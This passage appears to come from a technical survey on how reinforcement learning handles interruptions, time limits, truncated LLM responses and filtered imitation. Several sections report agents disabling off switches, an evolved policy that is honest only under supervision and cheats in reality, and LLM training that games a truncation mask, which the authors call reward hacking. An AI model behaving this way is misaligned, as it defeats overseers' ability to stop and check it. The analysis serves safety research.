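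El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a new standard for agents that learn alongside each other, because one agent's best policy isn't defined until the others' policies are fixed, and learners that keep adapting to one another may never settle. Their standard, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, has two conditions. Every agent must still be able to explore everything, and the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, the state and the action taken, must not depend on how often people interrupt.

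Q-learners that can see every agent's actions meet this standard, but independent learners, which see only their own, do not. The proof that independent learners fail uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both get a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent has learned to choose 0, except that it picks at random 20% of the time. If the first agent chooses 0, it matches 90% of the time. Now suppose that in nine rounds out of ten, an operator forces the second agent to choose 1. Choosing 0 then matches only 9% of the time, and choosing 1 matches 91% of the time. The first agent switches to 1, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

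The proposed fix is for all the agents to discard any step in which one of them was interrupted. After each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether this happened. In the matching game, the second agent again chooses 0 in 90% of the remaining rounds. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove more generally, under their assumptions, that for a given state, action and set of current estimates, the interruption rate does not affect the probability of each next state and reward in the remaining steps.

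Deleting steps works here because the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome. In their model, that decision depends on the state of the stop button and a random draw, both fixed before anyone acts, so a step's chance of being kept can't depend on the reward or next state it produced. Deleting a whole episode, as in the earlier example, also removes the steps before the interruption, and whether those are kept depends on where they led.

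The method therefore depends on when and why the operator steps in. Suppose the second agent's operator intervenes only when they see that it is about to play 0. The second agent then plays 1 in every round that is kept, and the first agent concludes that playing 0 never earns a reward. The same would happen if an operator waited to see a step's outcome before marking it as interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that removing all transitions into and out of a state would make it seem unreachable. The method also suits only one-step learners, because a Monte Carlo learner's returns still include the results of later interruptions even after the interrupted steps are deleted.

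### Which algorithms ignore an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a learner is off-policy or on-policy does not reliably predict how it responds to interruptions. Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2017, after testing both kinds, that off-policy learners such as Q-learning ignore interruptions and on-policy learners such as Sarsa adapt to them.

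They study a *modified-action Markov decision process*, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one addition, a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability of each action actually happening when the agent's policy is $\pi$. It covers interruptions, but also safety constraints, worn-out motors and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding what to allow. What an algorithm learns then depends on the equation it is trying to satisfy:

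- Q-learning solves for the best policy in a world without modifications, so it ignores them.
- *Virtual Sarsa*, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy as Safe-Sarsa does, ends up with the same solution. It is on-policy, which is enough to refute the simple rule.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary kind, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one. It may steer away from states where people override it, but it has no incentive to disguise its current action.
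- Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and keep whatever scores well, take account of everything.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small simulated world. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation, where working honestly earns 0 and cheating earns 1, and doing it for real, where working honestly earns 2 and cheating earns 3. One time in ten, it gets the option it didn't choose. Before any real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs, and the average rewards below follow from these rules.

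| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Cheats | 2.7 |

The evolved policy behaves well only where the supervisor is looking. Q-learning earns the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it is among the preferable agents, because the supervisor catches it every time, which reveals that the reward is faulty.

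Two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues show a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, the agent can disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the other, it can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone but drink the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoid the whisky but disable the switch. The algorithms don't distinguish an operator's override from the whisky's effect, because both are differences between the action chosen and the action taken.

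The designer can sometimes separate the two by choosing what to log. If the designer logged the action the agent *chose* in the whisky world, the stumbling would appear as a consequence of that action, and Q-learning would learn to stay sober. Logging the chosen action for the off switch, however, would bring back the warehouse robot's problem, because a forced stop would then count against whatever the agent had been trying to do.

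### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite set of states, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and endless exploration. This exploration is very slow. Under another of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the chance of a random action and the chance of ignoring a signal both fall as one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. In a state with two actions, if the operator signals at every visit to impose the same action and the agent also currently prefers it, the agent will try the other about seven times in its first million visits. The exploration requirement also conflicts with what operators want, because they most want to be obeyed in dangerous states, where the agent must sometimes disobey to find out what would happen.

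Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment, so a small state space isn't essential in principle. But nobody can build that agent, because it is uncomputable. They left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, where people would want the agent to plan ahead and leave its work in good order.

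Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to the assumptions that the agent sees its situation correctly and that operators can interrupt it in any state. In their example, an attacker makes a dangerous state, where nobody can interrupt the agent, look like a safe one in which it has learned what to do. The agent then repeats the same action forever unless it still explores. Keeping a little randomness lets it eventually escape, but also means it never quite follows the best policy.

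Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones whose policy had a memory to cross busy airspace while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and discarded the overridden steps only in part. They left those steps out of the policy's update, since the policy hadn't chosen the actions, but used them in the value estimates and still passed them through the drone's memory.

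This kept the policy from being credited for someone else's steering, but it didn't make handing back control safe. In 15% of paired test flights, the standard drone collided after the supervisor returned control but not on the same flight without an override. To isolate the role of memory, the experimenters copied an interrupted drone's memory into one flying the same route undisturbed, and later collisions rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory when the supervisor returned control made matters worse. Redesigned networks that received the policy's last proposed action, and a flag showing whether the supervisor had replaced it, cut the collision figure to between 4% and 6%.

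The experiment can't show whether telling an agent about its interruptions leads it to avoid them, because the training overrides came at random times and the drone could not affect how likely they were.

### What an interruption could teach

An agent that ignores interruptions also ignores the information in them. People usually step in because the agent is doing something wrong, and what they do next often shows how to correct it. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes robots that learned from experience selected because something had gone wrong. They were trained to imitate the segments in which an operator had taken over. After two rounds, their average success rate across seven tasks had risen by 49.1 percentage points, and they did better than robots trained on additional full demonstrations.

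A learner can infer only part of a task from the fact that someone intervened. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop that triggered when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner whose only goal was to avoid stops kept away from the ground altogether. It could learn from the stops to avoid one kind of bad landing, but not that it was supposed to land. Their method penalizes stops while keeping the policy close to an earlier one that already reflected some knowledge of the task, and a learner trained this way did land.

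They then compared the two methods with stops triggered by any clearly inferior action, a much more informative signal. The avoidance-only learner landed successfully 62% of the time and the combined method 99%. When each stop came 32 steps late, the figures were 1% and 99%. The supervisors were computer models, so we can't tell from these results how well either method would work with a human supervisor.

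One of their checks reproduces the warehouse robot's problem in a modern neural-network learner. They set the penalty for a stop to zero, so training should have left the policy roughly as it was. But they recorded each stop as the end of the task, so the learner was trained as if no further reward could follow. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed, even though the algorithm was off-policy. The remedy was to end the episode but still add the discounted estimated value of the next state, $\gamma V(s')$, to the last reward, as if the task had continued.

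## Episodes cut short or dropped: time limits and length caps

The lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops that carried no penalty, because its training data recorded each stop as the end of the task. Time limits can cause the same error. Engineers often reset a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps so that training covers a wider range of situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a common mistake to treat these resets as the end of the task.

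### What a time limit does to value estimates

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on its feet, and can stay on its feet indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its true return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If every episode stops after 100 steps and the learner assumes that nothing follows, the return from the first step is only

$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{99} = \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 63.4$$

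With ten steps to go it is 9.6, although the robot is balancing as well as ever.

If the learner's observations don't show how far into the episode it is, it has to blend these figures into one estimate. A Monte Carlo learner that averages the returns from all 100 steps gets about 37. For a one-step learner, balancing leads to more balancing 99 times in 100 and to nothing once in 100, so its estimate $V$ settles where $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V$, at about 50. A Q-learner would therefore choose an action that ended the task for a single reward of 60 over continued balancing, which is worth 100.

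The time limit in this example cuts episodes off at step 100 however they are going, so it does not select by outcome. Every recorded reward and movement is accurate, and the learner's only error is about what comes after the last step.

Pardo and colleagues' remedy, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, is the one that rescued the lunar lander: at a time-out, the learner keeps estimating as if the task had continued. A learner that uses whole returns does this by adding the discounted estimate for the state in which the episode stopped:

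$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\,v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\big]$$

Here $G_{t:T}$ is the return collected before the limit $T$. For the balancing robot, the sum is $63.4 + 0.366 \times 100 = 100$.

Pardo and colleagues tested this with PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training on episodes of 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected learner reached far more targets than the standard one.

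Partial-episode bootstrapping also made old experience safer to reuse. An agent that lingers in a state will sometimes time out there, while one that passes through quickly never will, so the apparent chance of the task ending in that state depends on the agent's behavior. Time-outs stored in a replay buffer therefore go out of date as the policy changes. On a grid task with a 200-step limit, Q-learning's performance fell sharply as the buffer grew, but with partial-episode bootstrapping the buffer's size made almost no difference.

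The method relies on the agent's estimate of what happens after the limit. If episodes always start in the same place and end before the agent reaches some part of the world, it never gets data to correct its estimates there. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states.

### When the clock is part of the task

Some tasks really do end when time runs out. In those tasks, the learner shouldn't count rewards beyond the limit, and it needs to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 for every further step. The best plan is to wait and then jump on the last step. Unless the episode lasts only one step, an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

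A small grid world shows how much the choice matters. One corner pays 50 and the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, staying put is free, and episodes end after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learners:

| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Recorded as a real ending, time left hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even when it is out of reach |
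| Recorded as a real ending, time left shown | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Estimates continue past the limit | Head for the goal that pays 50 |

The standard treatment of time limits doesn't give the best policy for either a three-step task or a task with no limit. The agent learns the best policy for the three-step task if it is shown the time left, and for the unlimited task if its value estimates continue past the cutoff.

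Adding the remaining time to PPO's input significantly improved its performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks. Standard PPO often did as well early in training but then levelled off. Agents that still fall over rarely reach the time limit, so the limit causes more trouble as they improve. With a 300-step limit, a Hopper agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is a good strategy if only those 300 steps count, but it would leave a robot that is meant to keep moving on the ground.

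### What a policy gradient learns from dropped episodes

Language models also have a limit on the number of tokens in a response. A response that reaches it usually has no final answer, so a checker scores it as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. GRPO has no value estimates to fill in for the missing part, so many engineers leave truncated responses out of the update by setting their advantages to zero. This is called *overlong filtering* or a *truncation mask*. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual justification that punishing good reasoning for its length may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

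Leaving a response out may sound neutral, but its effect depends on the baseline. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy produces a response the filter keeps, and $m$ the average reward of the kept responses. Let $K$ be 1 for a kept response and 0 for a dropped one. The average update for a prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi\big] = \nabla_\theta(pm) - b\,\nabla_\theta p$$

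This follows because $p$ is the total probability of all the responses that the filter would keep, and $pm$ is the same total with each response multiplied by its reward. If we treat the baseline $b$ as a fixed number, the right-hand side is also the gradient of

$$pm + (1-p)\,b$$

So the policy changes as if every dropped response had earned a reward of $b$. When nothing is dropped, $p$ is always 1 and the baseline $b$ has no effect on the average update, as shown earlier. With a filter, $b$ does affect the average update, because the dropped responses no longer help cancel the baseline terms.

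With no baseline, $b = 0$, and a dropped response counts as a reward of 0. If wrong answers also earn 0, dropping a truncated response is then the same as marking it wrong. (*DAPO* gives wrong answers −1, and under that scheme 0 would be halfway between wrong and right.)

With the average of the kept responses as the baseline, $b = m$, and the update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta(pm) - m\,\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta m$$

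The update now pushes the policy towards higher $m = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{kept}]$ but doesn't reward it for having more episodes kept. The policy can therefore raise $m$ by finishing only when its answer is likely to be right.

Suppose a model can answer a question briefly or at length. Short answers always finish and are right 60% of the time. Long answers finish half the time, and those that finish are right 90% of the time.

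| Treatment of truncated answers | Short answers | Long answers | The model moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Short |
| Dropped, with baseline $b$ | 0.60 | 0.45 + 0.5$b$ | Long, if $b$ is above 0.3 |
| Dropped, with the average of kept answers as baseline | 0.60 | 0.90 | Long |

In the last case, the model ends up writing only long answers. Its accuracy on finished answers rises from 60% to 90%, so anyone monitoring only those would conclude that training had improved the model. But half its answers never finish, so its accuracy on all questions falls from 60% to 45%.

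The derivation doesn't depend on the dropped responses being too long, so it also applies to responses that a filter removes because they look like cheating. A filter can favour short responses even if length isn't one of its criteria. If it rejects a whole response when any single token breaks a rule, a response's chance of surviving shrinks exponentially with its length, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

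### Skywork's comparison of three treatments

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran an experiment that closely matches this analysis. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, with 16 responses per prompt and a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K). They observe that accuracy on a prompt is the chance of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers, or $pm$ in the notation above. A model can raise its accuracy by improving either.

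Without a mask, the model first became more likely to finish its responses. At the start of one such run, about 40% of responses were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because this share fell sharply, while accuracy on finished responses dropped. That drop may have occurred because responses to hard questions that used to exceed the length limit began to finish, lowering the average, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model was reasoning less well.

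He and colleagues then compared three treatments:

- With no mask, truncated responses scored 0 like any wrong answer.
- With the mask applied *before* the group average, truncated responses had no advantage of their own and didn't count towards the mean and standard deviation used for the others.
- With the mask applied *after* the group average, truncated responses still counted as zeros in the mean and standard deviation, but had no advantage of their own.

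Masking before the average makes the baseline the mean of the kept answers, which led to the result in the last row of the table. Accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues describe this as apparently a form of reward hacking. It happened because the engineers had removed the penalty for not finishing, not because the checker graded answers incorrectly.

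Masking after the average gave results between the other two, which the derivation also predicts. The baseline is then the mean over all responses, $pm$, and the average update is

$$\nabla_\theta(pm) - pm\,\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta m + (1-p)\,m\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Without a mask, the last term would be $m\,\nabla_\theta p$. Masking after the average therefore keeps some pressure to finish, but multiplies it by the share of responses that are truncated. At 40% truncation, the pressure is 40% as strong as it would be without the mask, and it weakens as truncation becomes rarer.

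This is only sometimes enough. It fails in the earlier example because the baseline never falls below 0.45, and training favors long answers whenever the baseline is above 0.3. But suppose that finished long answers are right only 70% of the time. With no mask, the model still writes short answers and is right 60% of the time. With the mask before the average, it moves entirely to long answers and is right 35% of the time. With the mask after the average, the shift stops once 40% of its answers are long, because the baseline has then dropped to 0.5 and training favors neither kind of answer, which leaves the model right 50% of the time.

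Masking can also remove a prompt's entire training signal. If eight of 16 responses finish and all eight are correct, masking the unfinished ones before computing the average leaves only identical rewards. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt even though it failed to finish half of its responses.

He et al. had tried masks because they feared that a short limit would teach the model to stop reasoning too early. They found little sign of this. When they tested the three models on AIME 2024, a US high-school maths competition, with a 32K-token limit, all three were equally accurate, but the model trained without a mask used far fewer tokens. In the full training run, which used no mask, the 8K stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy at 32K stayed comparable. When they later raised the training limit, both length and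 accuracy increased.

### The same problem in a learned baseline

PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the reward. Engineers who drop truncated responses from the policy's training must also decide whether to drop them from the critic's. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can determine whether training works. A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict $\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{kept}]$, and with that baseline, training pushes the policy neither toward finishing nor away from it.

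They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems that award graded scores, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Truncated responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Used by both policy and critic | Repeated collapses in reward |
| Dropped from both | Reward on finished responses rose, but nearly all responses became truncated and overall reward stayed low |
| Dropped from the policy's update only | The highest reward and the most stable training of the three |

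With a critic that sees everything, the baseline is the average over all responses, as it is when GRPO applies the mask after the group average. The policy therefore feels some pressure to finish as long as finished responses earn more than truncated ones. (The exact equivalence holds when we treat a whole response as one action. A critic that makes a prediction at every token is biased in a similar way, but the policy's update need not match the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{kept}]$.)

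Dropping truncated responses only from the policy's update did not remove all the instability. Near step 160, truncation spiked and reward fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining instability partly to prompts with highly variable rewards, which have an outsized influence on the critic. They reduce the weight of these prompts by dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. In principle, this does not bias the critic's estimates, because the weight depends on the prompt rather than on the outcome of any one response. However, they calculate the weight from the same responses that train the critic, which they acknowledge can introduce some bias.

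The complete method, which also uses smaller batches for the critic, stayed stable on programming, maths and web-search tasks. Its best validation scores were 14.9%, 2.3% and 9.5% higher than plain PPO's, in relative terms. Each comparison uses one run per method, so the small gain in maths could easily be due to chance.

### Why experiments on overlong filtering disagree

Other teams have found that leaving out truncated responses helps. In *DAPO*, adding overlong filtering to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the filter at four successive stages of maths training. It clearly helped when the limit was 8K tokens, helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K, and did harm at 32K.

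A likely reason is that truncated responses are more often real failures at 32K than at 8K. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of responses ran over the limit, and many of these were probably on their way to a right answer, so scoring them as wrong added a lot of noise. At 32K, a model has room to finish most of the problems it can solve.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the truncated text in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* and found evidence for this. Their filter brought clear gains at a limit of 8K and little at 20K. At 20K it mainly removed responses that repeated themselves or never stopped, whereas at 8K it removed more responses that were simply long. They also report that the filter reduced the proportion of truncated responses that were stuck in a loop, and suggest that it helps a model learn when to stop. But that proportion could also fall just because more responses without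 loops ran over the limit.

The stage of training matters too, because a model adapts to its limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used no mask and a limit of only 3,072 tokens in *PAEC*. The limit truncated about a tenth of responses at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low. They note that the limit may have selected against long responses, and that a larger one might have helped models that need longer chains of reasoning.

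Learning to write shorter responses can make later training with a longer cap more effective. In the AceReason-Nemotron experiments, the stage with an 8K-token cap lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, as responses shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. The 16K stage then raised accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage.

By the 32K stage, penalizing truncated responses had become better than filtering them out. The model trained without the filter scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on a set of coding problems, compared with 70.2% and 45.1% for the model trained with it. The unfiltered model was still ahead when both could use 64K tokens, which counts against the idea that filtering prepares a model for longer responses. The AIME gap is modest, since these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

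The length limit doesn't fully explain when masking helps. At 8K, the AceReason-Nemotron team found a clear benefit from masking, but He and colleagues found none, even though their model had at least as many truncated responses at the start. The two teams used different starting models and training data, and either difference could matter. A high limit isn't enough to make filtering safe either. Zhou and colleagues saw runaway truncation at 32K, in a task with graded scores, where continuing an attempt may keep yielding improvements.

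Several methods try to avoid penalizing sound reasoning for being cut off while still discouraging responses that exceed the limit. *DAPO* adds a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480. Adding this raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos over several turns, masks responses that exceed its turn limit but still counts them in the group average, which keeps some of the pressure to finish.

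Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, mask only some truncated responses when training models to write code. A response qualifies if it reaches the limit, the checker has not marked it incorrect, and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, which rules out simple loops. The method masks a random share $\rho$ of the qualifying responses and penalizes the rest. If wrong answers earn 0, a qualifying response counts on average as a reward of $\rho b$, so raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 moves the method from scoring truncation as 0 to dropping it. In the example with short and long answers, $b = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.3$ would make long answers worth $0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and the model would stick to short ones.

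In Li and colleagues' experiments, masking all truncated responses made performance rise quickly and then fall. Masking a smaller share gave slower progress but a higher peak. It did not necessarily keep responses short, since they grew about as fast when 30% of the truncated ones were masked as when all were.

### Dropping groups with equal rewards

One common filter removes every group whose responses all earn the same reward. Although it selects by outcome, it does almost no harm, because GRPO already learns nothing from these groups. Removing them changes only the number of groups the training code averages over. If 16 of 64 groups have mixed results, averaging over 16 instead of 64 makes the step four times as large and leaves its direction unchanged.

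*DAPO* also replaces the removed groups. It keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers, a procedure called *dynamic sampling*. This doesn't favour any prompt more than ordinary GRPO does. A prompt that rarely gives mixed results appears in fewer batches, but in ordinary GRPO it would have contributed zero just as often. Each update is less noisy because it draws on a larger number of informative groups. Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any of *DAPO*'s techniques. However, the model has to generate extra text, which the training code then discards.

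*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) deliberately uses truncation to change what the model prefers. A group in which every answer is correct normally provides no training signal. In these groups, the method cuts off any answer that is unusually long for its group and rescores it. If the cut removes the final answer, the shortened version fails and gets a large negative advantage. The group then discourages long answers to questions the model already answers correctly.

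Dropping equal-reward groups does more than change the step size when the loss contains other terms. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting from a reference model or a bonus for keeping word choices varied (an *entropy* bonus). These terms act on every response, including those with zero advantage. If only 16 of 64 groups have mixed results, the reward affects a quarter of the responses while the other terms affect all of them. He and colleagues drop equal-reward groups because the relative weight of the other terms would otherwise grow and could make training less stable. The drawback is that the penalty no longer limits drift on the dropped prompts.

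A critic trained only on the remaining groups would also be biased. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time and writes eight answers per group. All eight are right in 43% of groups. Without those groups, the average reward is about 0.82, so the critic would underestimate how well the model does on that prompt.

Removing prompts permanently is more drastic than leaving them out of one batch. At the start of each stage, He and colleagues discard the prompts that the model answered perfectly in the previous stage, and Liu, Yang and colleagues do something similar in the later stages of their training. This concentrates training on hard problems, but it also changes the mix of prompts the model has to do well on. Some prompts will be removed by luck, since a model that is right 90% of the time on a prompt has a 19% chance of getting 16 answers out of 16. With dynamic sampling,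 such a prompt can return to training as soon as the model gets an answer wrong, but once it is deleted, the model gets no more practice on it, even if later training makes its answers worse.

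## Keeping only the successes: rejection sampling and filtered imitation

The simplest way to learn from outcomes is to throw away the failures and copy the rest. An engineer has a model write several answers to each prompt, keeps those that a checker marks as right, and trains the model to make them more probable, as if a person had written them as examples. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek's engineers used this method, called rejection sampling, for DeepSeek-R1. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is another version, and the whole family can be called *filtered imitation*.

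Keeping only the successes makes a filter about as outcome-dependent as it can be. A learner that estimated values from the kept runs would conclude that everything works. Filtered imitation changes the policy without estimating values, based on how often each action appears among the successes. An action that often fails appears there less often, so failures affect the policy even though the learner never sees them.

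### What imitating successes maximizes

Imitation moves the policy along $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y|x)$ for each kept answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Suppose the model writes $M$ answers to the prompt, and $R_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding up the kept answers' contributions and dividing by $M$ gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_i|x)$$

Training on only the correct answers is an ordinary policy-gradient update with a baseline of zero. On average it equals $\nabla_\theta\, p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. Wrong answers would have been multiplied by zero, so deleting them doesn't change the update.

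The match holds only for the first step, because after that the policy has changed but the kept answers still come from the old one. If the engineer keeps training on the same answers, the model drifts towards reproducing them. This may be why fresh correct answers eventually worked better than old ones in *DeepSeekMath*.

What the procedure maximizes also depends on a detail that looks like bookkeeping, the number the engineer divides by. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider an engineer who keeps sampling until each prompt has produced a fixed number of right answers, then averages over those. The expected update is

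$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y|x) \mid y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p(x)}{p(x)} = \nabla_\theta \ln p(x)$$

Training now maximizes the average *logarithm* of the success rate $p$, so an extra percentage point of success on a prompt counts in proportion to $1/p$. It counts nine times as much on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time as on one that it solves 90% of the time. Both prompts supply the same number of right answers to the training set, whereas with a fixed number of samples the easy prompt would supply nine times as many.

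Davis and Recht apply the same analysis to GRPO. If we replace the group's mean and standard deviation with their true values, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives each prompt a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

| Success rate on the prompt | Fixed number of samples | Sampling until success | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

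Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the learning rate can rescale a whole column. GRPO's difficulty bias gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard prompts, while sampling until success gives extra weight only to the hard ones.

Many engineers compromise by drawing a fixed number $M$ of answers to each prompt, averaging over the correct ones, and skipping the prompt if there are none. If each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the prompt's weight is then $\big(1-(1-p)^M\big)/p$, which never exceeds $M$. With eight answers, a prompt that the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets a weight of 7.7 instead of 100, because all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time.

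These differences matter when the model has to trade success on one prompt for success on another. All three quantities rise with $p$, so they have the same optimum for a single prompt, or for many prompts if the model can solve them all at once. But suppose a change in the policy would raise one prompt's success rate from 10% to 20% and lower another's from 90% to 70%. Average success falls from 50% to 45%, and GRPO's objective falls too. The sum of the logarithms rises from −2.41 to −1.97, so training that samples until success would push the policy towards the change. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the plain success rate, but they say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts.

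Giving hard prompts more weight is riskier when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model never solves one prompt correctly, but 1% of its answers reach the right number through a wrong derivation and pass. Suppose it solves a second prompt half the time. If both prompts are sampled the same number of times, the training set contains one of these flukes for every 50 right answers to the second prompt, but if each is sampled until an answer passes, it contains equal numbers of both.

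### When a run succeeds by luck

With right-or-wrong rewards, an action's chance of surviving the filter equals its expected reward, so the action that survives most often is the best one. This no longer holds when rewards vary in size and the engineer keeps only the runs that score above some threshold.

Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. The sure 5 is better, since the gamble averages 3. But if an engineer keeps only runs that return at least 8, every kept run is a gamble that returned 10, and a model that imitates them will always gamble. A threshold of 4 would instead favour the sure 5. In both cases the filter favours the action most likely to clear the threshold, whatever its average return.

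A hard threshold is one way of weighting runs by their returns. If a run with return $R$ gets a weight of $w(R)$ and the policy fits the weighted runs exactly, then each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\mathbb{E}[w(R)\mid a]$. Only the average weight of each action matters:

| Weight on a run with return $R$ | Average weight, sure 5 | Average weight, gamble | The policy moves towards |
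|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $R \ge 8$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.3 | The gamble |
| 1 if $R \ge 4$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.3 | The sure 5 |
| $R$ | 5 | 3 | The sure 5 |
| $e^{R/2}$ | 12.2 | 45.2 | The gamble |
| $e^{R/10}$ | 1.65 | 1.52 | The sure 5 |

Weighting in proportion to the return gives the right answer because it makes the average weight proportional to the average return. Exponential weights exaggerate high returns, and how much depends on the *temperature*, the number that divides $R$. At a temperature of 2, one 10 from the gamble counts for as much as twelve sure 5s. At a temperature of 10, it counts for less than two. The choice between the gamble and the sure 5 flips at a temperature of about 5.9, but an engineer can't calculate that figure without knowing the gamble's odds.

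Imitation with weights proportional to return is called *reward-weighted regression*. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that each round changes the policy to

$$\pi_{n+1}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_n(a|s)\,Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}$$

where $V^{\pi_n}(s)$ is the average of the Q-values under the current policy. The expected return in a state never falls, and it rises by at least the variance of the Q-values divided by their average. In the example, a policy that picks each action half the time earns 4. The variance is 1, so the next policy should earn 4.25, and it does, by taking the sure 5 in 62.5% of runs. After ten rounds it takes the sure 5 in 99.4% of them.

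Štrupl and colleagues proved that these rounds converge to the best possible policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability, all rewards are positive and the learner can represent every policy and value exactly. The last condition rules out most neural networks. The positive-reward condition is easier to meet, because the engineer can add a constant to every reward, but this slows learning. If we add 100 to both returns in the example, ten rounds bring the share of sure 5s to only 55%.

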